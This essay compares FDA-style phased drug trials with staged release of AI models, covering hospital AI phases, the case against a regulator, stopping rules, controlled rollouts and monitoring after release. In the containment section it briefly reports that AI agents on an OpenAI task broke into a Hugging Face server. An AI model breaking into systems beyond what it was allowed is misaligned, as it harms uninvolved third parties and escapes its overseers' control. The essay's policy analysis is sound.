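Jacqueline You and four colleagues adapted the drug phases for hospitals in 2025. Their scheme also covers software that doesn't count as a medical device. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe the phases:

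| Phase | What the hospital does with the AI |
|---|---|
| 1, safety | Runs it on old records, or silently on current ones, so that it can't affect anyone's care |
| 2, efficacy | Connects it to live patient data, with few staff able to see the results |
| 3, effectiveness | Lets staff use it in several clinics and compares it with standard care |
| 4, monitoring | Keeps checking its performance, and updates or retires it if that falls |

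A hospital that follows this scheme learns a good deal about an AI model before the model can harm a patient. A new drug can't be tested silently, because someone has to take it.

### The case against a regulator

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson called AI licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that an approval agency would probably fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, and that politicians would use it to punish companies they dislike. Cato considers that risk especially high for AI because people use AI to express themselves.

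Cato's main example is a White House order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Anthropic's public Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't enforce the order, so it suspended the models. Outsiders didn't know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

This is a good argument against secret, improvised decisions, but it also somewhat supports having a formal regulator. Cato concedes that FDA has to base its decisions on specific risks and that a formal process is more predictable. It wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and requires published reasons and a way to appeal.

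### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined the conditions that let FDA do its job. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The testing requirement and the approval decision strengthen each other. Companies follow the testing rules because they need approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. Drug companies also expect to seek approval for other products later, so they have a reason to keep FDA's trust.

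According to Carpenter and Ezell, phased drug approval works because the FDA knows what it is regulating and who makes it. Drug trials are hard to run in secret because they need hospitals, and a secret drug is hard to sell because insurers won't pay for it. Reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. They have had decades to develop measurements of liver damage, for example, and common harms occur often enough in trials to be analyzed statistically.

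Carpenter and Ezell doubt that these conditions hold for the most advanced AI models. The main obstacles they see are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development and the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe. They don't claim that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and under a 1906 law the US government could only inspect most drugs and remove them once they were on sale. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this plan, a severe disaster could happen before anyone has learned how to prevent it.

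### Does the product stay the same?

The 3,000 patients in Phase III take the same molecule that 40 volunteers took in Phase I, so the earlier results still apply. Researchers can also pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

AI developers retrain their models, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools. Customers who build products on a model change it further. Suppose several hundred organizations have 10 million conversations with a model during a limited release, and nothing goes seriously wrong. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of serious failures is 0.3 per million conversations. But if the developer updated the model four times at even intervals, the final version has had only 2 million conversations, and its limit is 1.5 per million, five times higher.

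The obvious solution is to freeze the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* is a paper on software that guides surgeons during gallbladder operations. It recommends testing a frozen version at other hospitals, then running it without showing surgeons its output, and only then using it in a few live operations.

Freezing a model has a drawback, though, because developers use early stages partly to find faults and fix them. A drug sponsor can lower the dose or exclude some patients, but it can't repair the molecule. If Google strengthened Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards after the limited release, as it planned, the public got a safer version, but one the testers hadn't tested.

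Developers can't repeat every test after every small change, and it is hard to say which changes are small. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a program that tries out real medical AI products under supervision, concluded in June 2026 that the type of change isn't enough to decide this, according to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*. A regulator also has to consider what the product does, who uses it and how much it does on its own. The British commission wants a way for manufacturers to get planned changes authorized in advance. That would suit routine updates, but a new model should start again from the first stage. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), which proposed an earlier set of phases for hospital AI, warns that a system that keeps learning may need to go through several phases again at the same time.

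### Can the first stage be contained?

When a first dose goes wrong, it harms the people who took it. The drug TGN1412 injured six men who had all agreed to take part in its trial. An AI model can also harm people who have never used it or heard of it. In 2026, for example, AI agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to be involved.

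Consent is a problem even when an AI system works as intended. The AI Now Institute distinguishes a system's users from its subjects, the people it is used on. An employer that buys hiring software is the user, but the subjects are the job applicants, who suffer if the software makes mistakes. A trial volunteer can consent, but nobody can get consent from everyone a model might affect.

AI models also differ from drugs in how they can be copied. A failed drug usually stays with the company, and few people would want to steal it. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can do this, and the developer can't take the model back.

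But a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers within about a day, whereas Biogen Idec couldn't undo two years of natalizumab treatment by stopping sales. A small first stage therefore protects users of this kind of model about as well as Phase I protects later patients. It gives much less protection against theft or a model that breaks into other companies' systems.

Those dangers make checks necessary before the first stage begins. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator should approve large training runs, or the data centers where they take place. Such runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice and report them. That reporting would work less well if developers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

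### Do harms grow with the number of users?

The number of people a drug harms grows roughly in proportion to the number who take it. Many AI failures, such as false medical advice or invented legal citations, follow the same pattern.

Deliberate misuse is different, because it depends on whether one of the few people with both the skill and the wish to do serious harm gets access. Suppose one user in 100,000 is such a person. A limited release to 5,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 5% chance of including at least one, while a general release to 100 million would include about 1,000. Developers also vet their early users, which lowers the 5% further. Months without an attack during a limited release would therefore be almost no evidence about the risk of attacks after a general one. A drug trial that enrolls only healthy people has a similar gap, but its sponsor isn't trying to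 keep out the people most likely to cause the harm.

Developers try to fill this gap by hiring experts to attack the model. This is more like the high-dose animal studies than a clinical trial, because the experts try in a few weeks what a determined criminal might try over months.

Such tests are weak because people only test for what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, none of which assumed a sharp enough fall in house prices. Toxicologists face this problem less often, because they examine all of an animal's organs.

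A limited release still reduces misuse while it lasts, even though the developer learns little about misuse from it.

### Is there a defined use and endpoint?

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT has no single use that a primary endpoint could measure. People ask it about tax returns and chest pain, and programmers let it operate their computers.

For this reason the AI Now Institute thinks FDA's approach fits finished applications best. The possible harms of the general models underneath may be impossible to list in advance, and the institute suggests looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. It also notes that policymakers have concentrated on safety and seldom ask for proof that AI does any good. FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because it knows how much the drug helps. A regulator that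 measured only an AI model's dangers would have no benefits to weigh them against.

The gallbladder software is much easier to test because its use is narrow. Surgeons want it to prevent bile duct injuries, so researchers can count those injuries. The paper warns that identifying anatomy accurately may not prevent them, just as suppressing extra heartbeats didn't prevent deaths. Major injuries are rare, so a proper test would need many hospitals and long follow-up. These difficulties are common in drug trials, and researchers know how to deal with them.

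Even when an AI system has a narrow use, its performance depends on the setting. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial methods, describes software that detected diabetic eye disease as well as specialists did when researchers tested it on stored images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at Cambridge, makes the general point that a hospital must ask whether a system "is being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose".

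Supporters of approval can reply that endpoints for drugs had to be developed too. Drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until a regulator demanded evidence, and scientists developed better trials and measurements partly in response. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cybersecurity model is a crude endpoint for one danger, and a regulator could ask for better ones. But developing them would take time, and would be much easier for a specific danger, such as help with building a virus, than for everything a general model might do.

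### Can a stage finish before the model is replaced?

Lawrence Tallon, who runs the MHRA, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that current regulation assumes a very long development time, which AI doesn't have. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. A one-year trial of the earlier model would still have been recruiting participants at that point. Even the eight-week laboratory trial of novices produced its results too late to cover the newest models.

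Drug companies can wait because a patent protects the new drug from copies for years, so it is still valuable when the trials end. An AI developer that spent a year on trials would bring an outdated product to market, unless its rivals had to wait too.

The best reply is that the speed of AI development can change. Drug companies would probably also move faster if nobody made them run trials. If every developer needed six months of evidence before a release, they would release fewer models and test each one more, which is what people like Hinton want. But patients and everyone else who could have used a better model sooner would lose something in the meantime, as children did during Merck's four-year rotavirus trial.

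Developers might also move to countries with looser rules, though Carpenter and Ezell note that this isn't inevitable. European drug regulators used to be more lenient than the FDA but became stricter over time, and many observers now consider them the stricter of the two. Still, AI harms cross borders much more easily than drug harms, so one lenient country would matter more.

A shorter stage can still reveal harms that appear quickly. The 13 days between Argon's limited and wider releases were enough to find a safeguard that failed often, but not to find out whether people become dependent on the model over several months. One-year trials were likewise too short to reveal natalizumab's brain infections.

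### Stopping rules

Developers could adopt stopping rules immediately, because the rules don't depend on biology. A stopping rule requires only something to count and a number that triggers a halt, both written down before the stage begins.

Suppose monitors flagged about 10 serious incidents a month when several hundred organizations used the previous model. The developer could promise to stop the rollout if the new model causes 17 or more in its first month with the same organizations. If the new model is as safe as the old one and used equally often, the rule will still stop the rollout about 3% of the time by chance. If it is twice as dangerous, the rule will stop the rollout about 78% of the time. Merck's limits for RotaTeq worked in much the same way.

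The rule assumes that incidents happen independently. A single flawed update could easily make that false, but the count would then rise quickly and the rule would work even better. The rule can't protect anyone if the first incident is a catastrophe.

Making the developer obey the rule is harder. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, and it might have set aside its own rule too. A drug sponsor that ignored its stopping rules would have to answer to an ethics board and the FDA. AI developers could at least publish the rule and let the evaluators they have agreed to give access report whether they followed it.

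### Controlled comparisons

The uplift trials have already shown that controlled comparisons work for AI. Park and colleagues add that researchers testing a hospital tool should compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. Comparing the software by itself with doctors would not test it as it will usually be used, which is to assist a doctor.

A staged release could also be a controlled experiment. Park and colleagues list the stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital eventually gets the tool, but in random order. Hospitals still waiting serve as the control group. Google could have drawn lots to decide which half of its 650 or so cybersecurity partners got Argon first, then compared how many security flaws each half fixed in the following month. Few organizations would lose anything, since most have to wait during a limited release anyway. Developers instead choose their first customers,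 so any difference between those customers and everyone else may only reflect who was chosen.

### Monitoring after release

In one respect, developers can monitor AI better than the FDA can monitor drugs, because they don't have to rely on doctors to report cases. A developer that runs a model on its own servers knows how many conversations took place and can search them for failures. But it sees only the conversation. If a user asks for a polite email and sends it to 10,000 pensioners as part of a fraud, the record may look harmless. If people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no record of their conversations.

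The Airlock report found that users check a system's output less carefully once it has proved reliable, so a doctor's supervision may protect patients less in the second year than in the first.

The drug industry's record suggests that allowing early release in return for later evidence is risky. When FDA approved new drugs in 2008, companies committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them (31%), according to Carpenter and Ezell. The AI Now Institute likewise finds that FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. The learner-plate scheme depends on this kind of later evidence. The British commission has asked for stronger powers for the MHRA, including fines, but an expiry date on the learner stage would probably do more. A manufacturer that hadn't delivered its evidence by then would lose its permission to sell, without the regulator having to prove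 that the product was dangerous.
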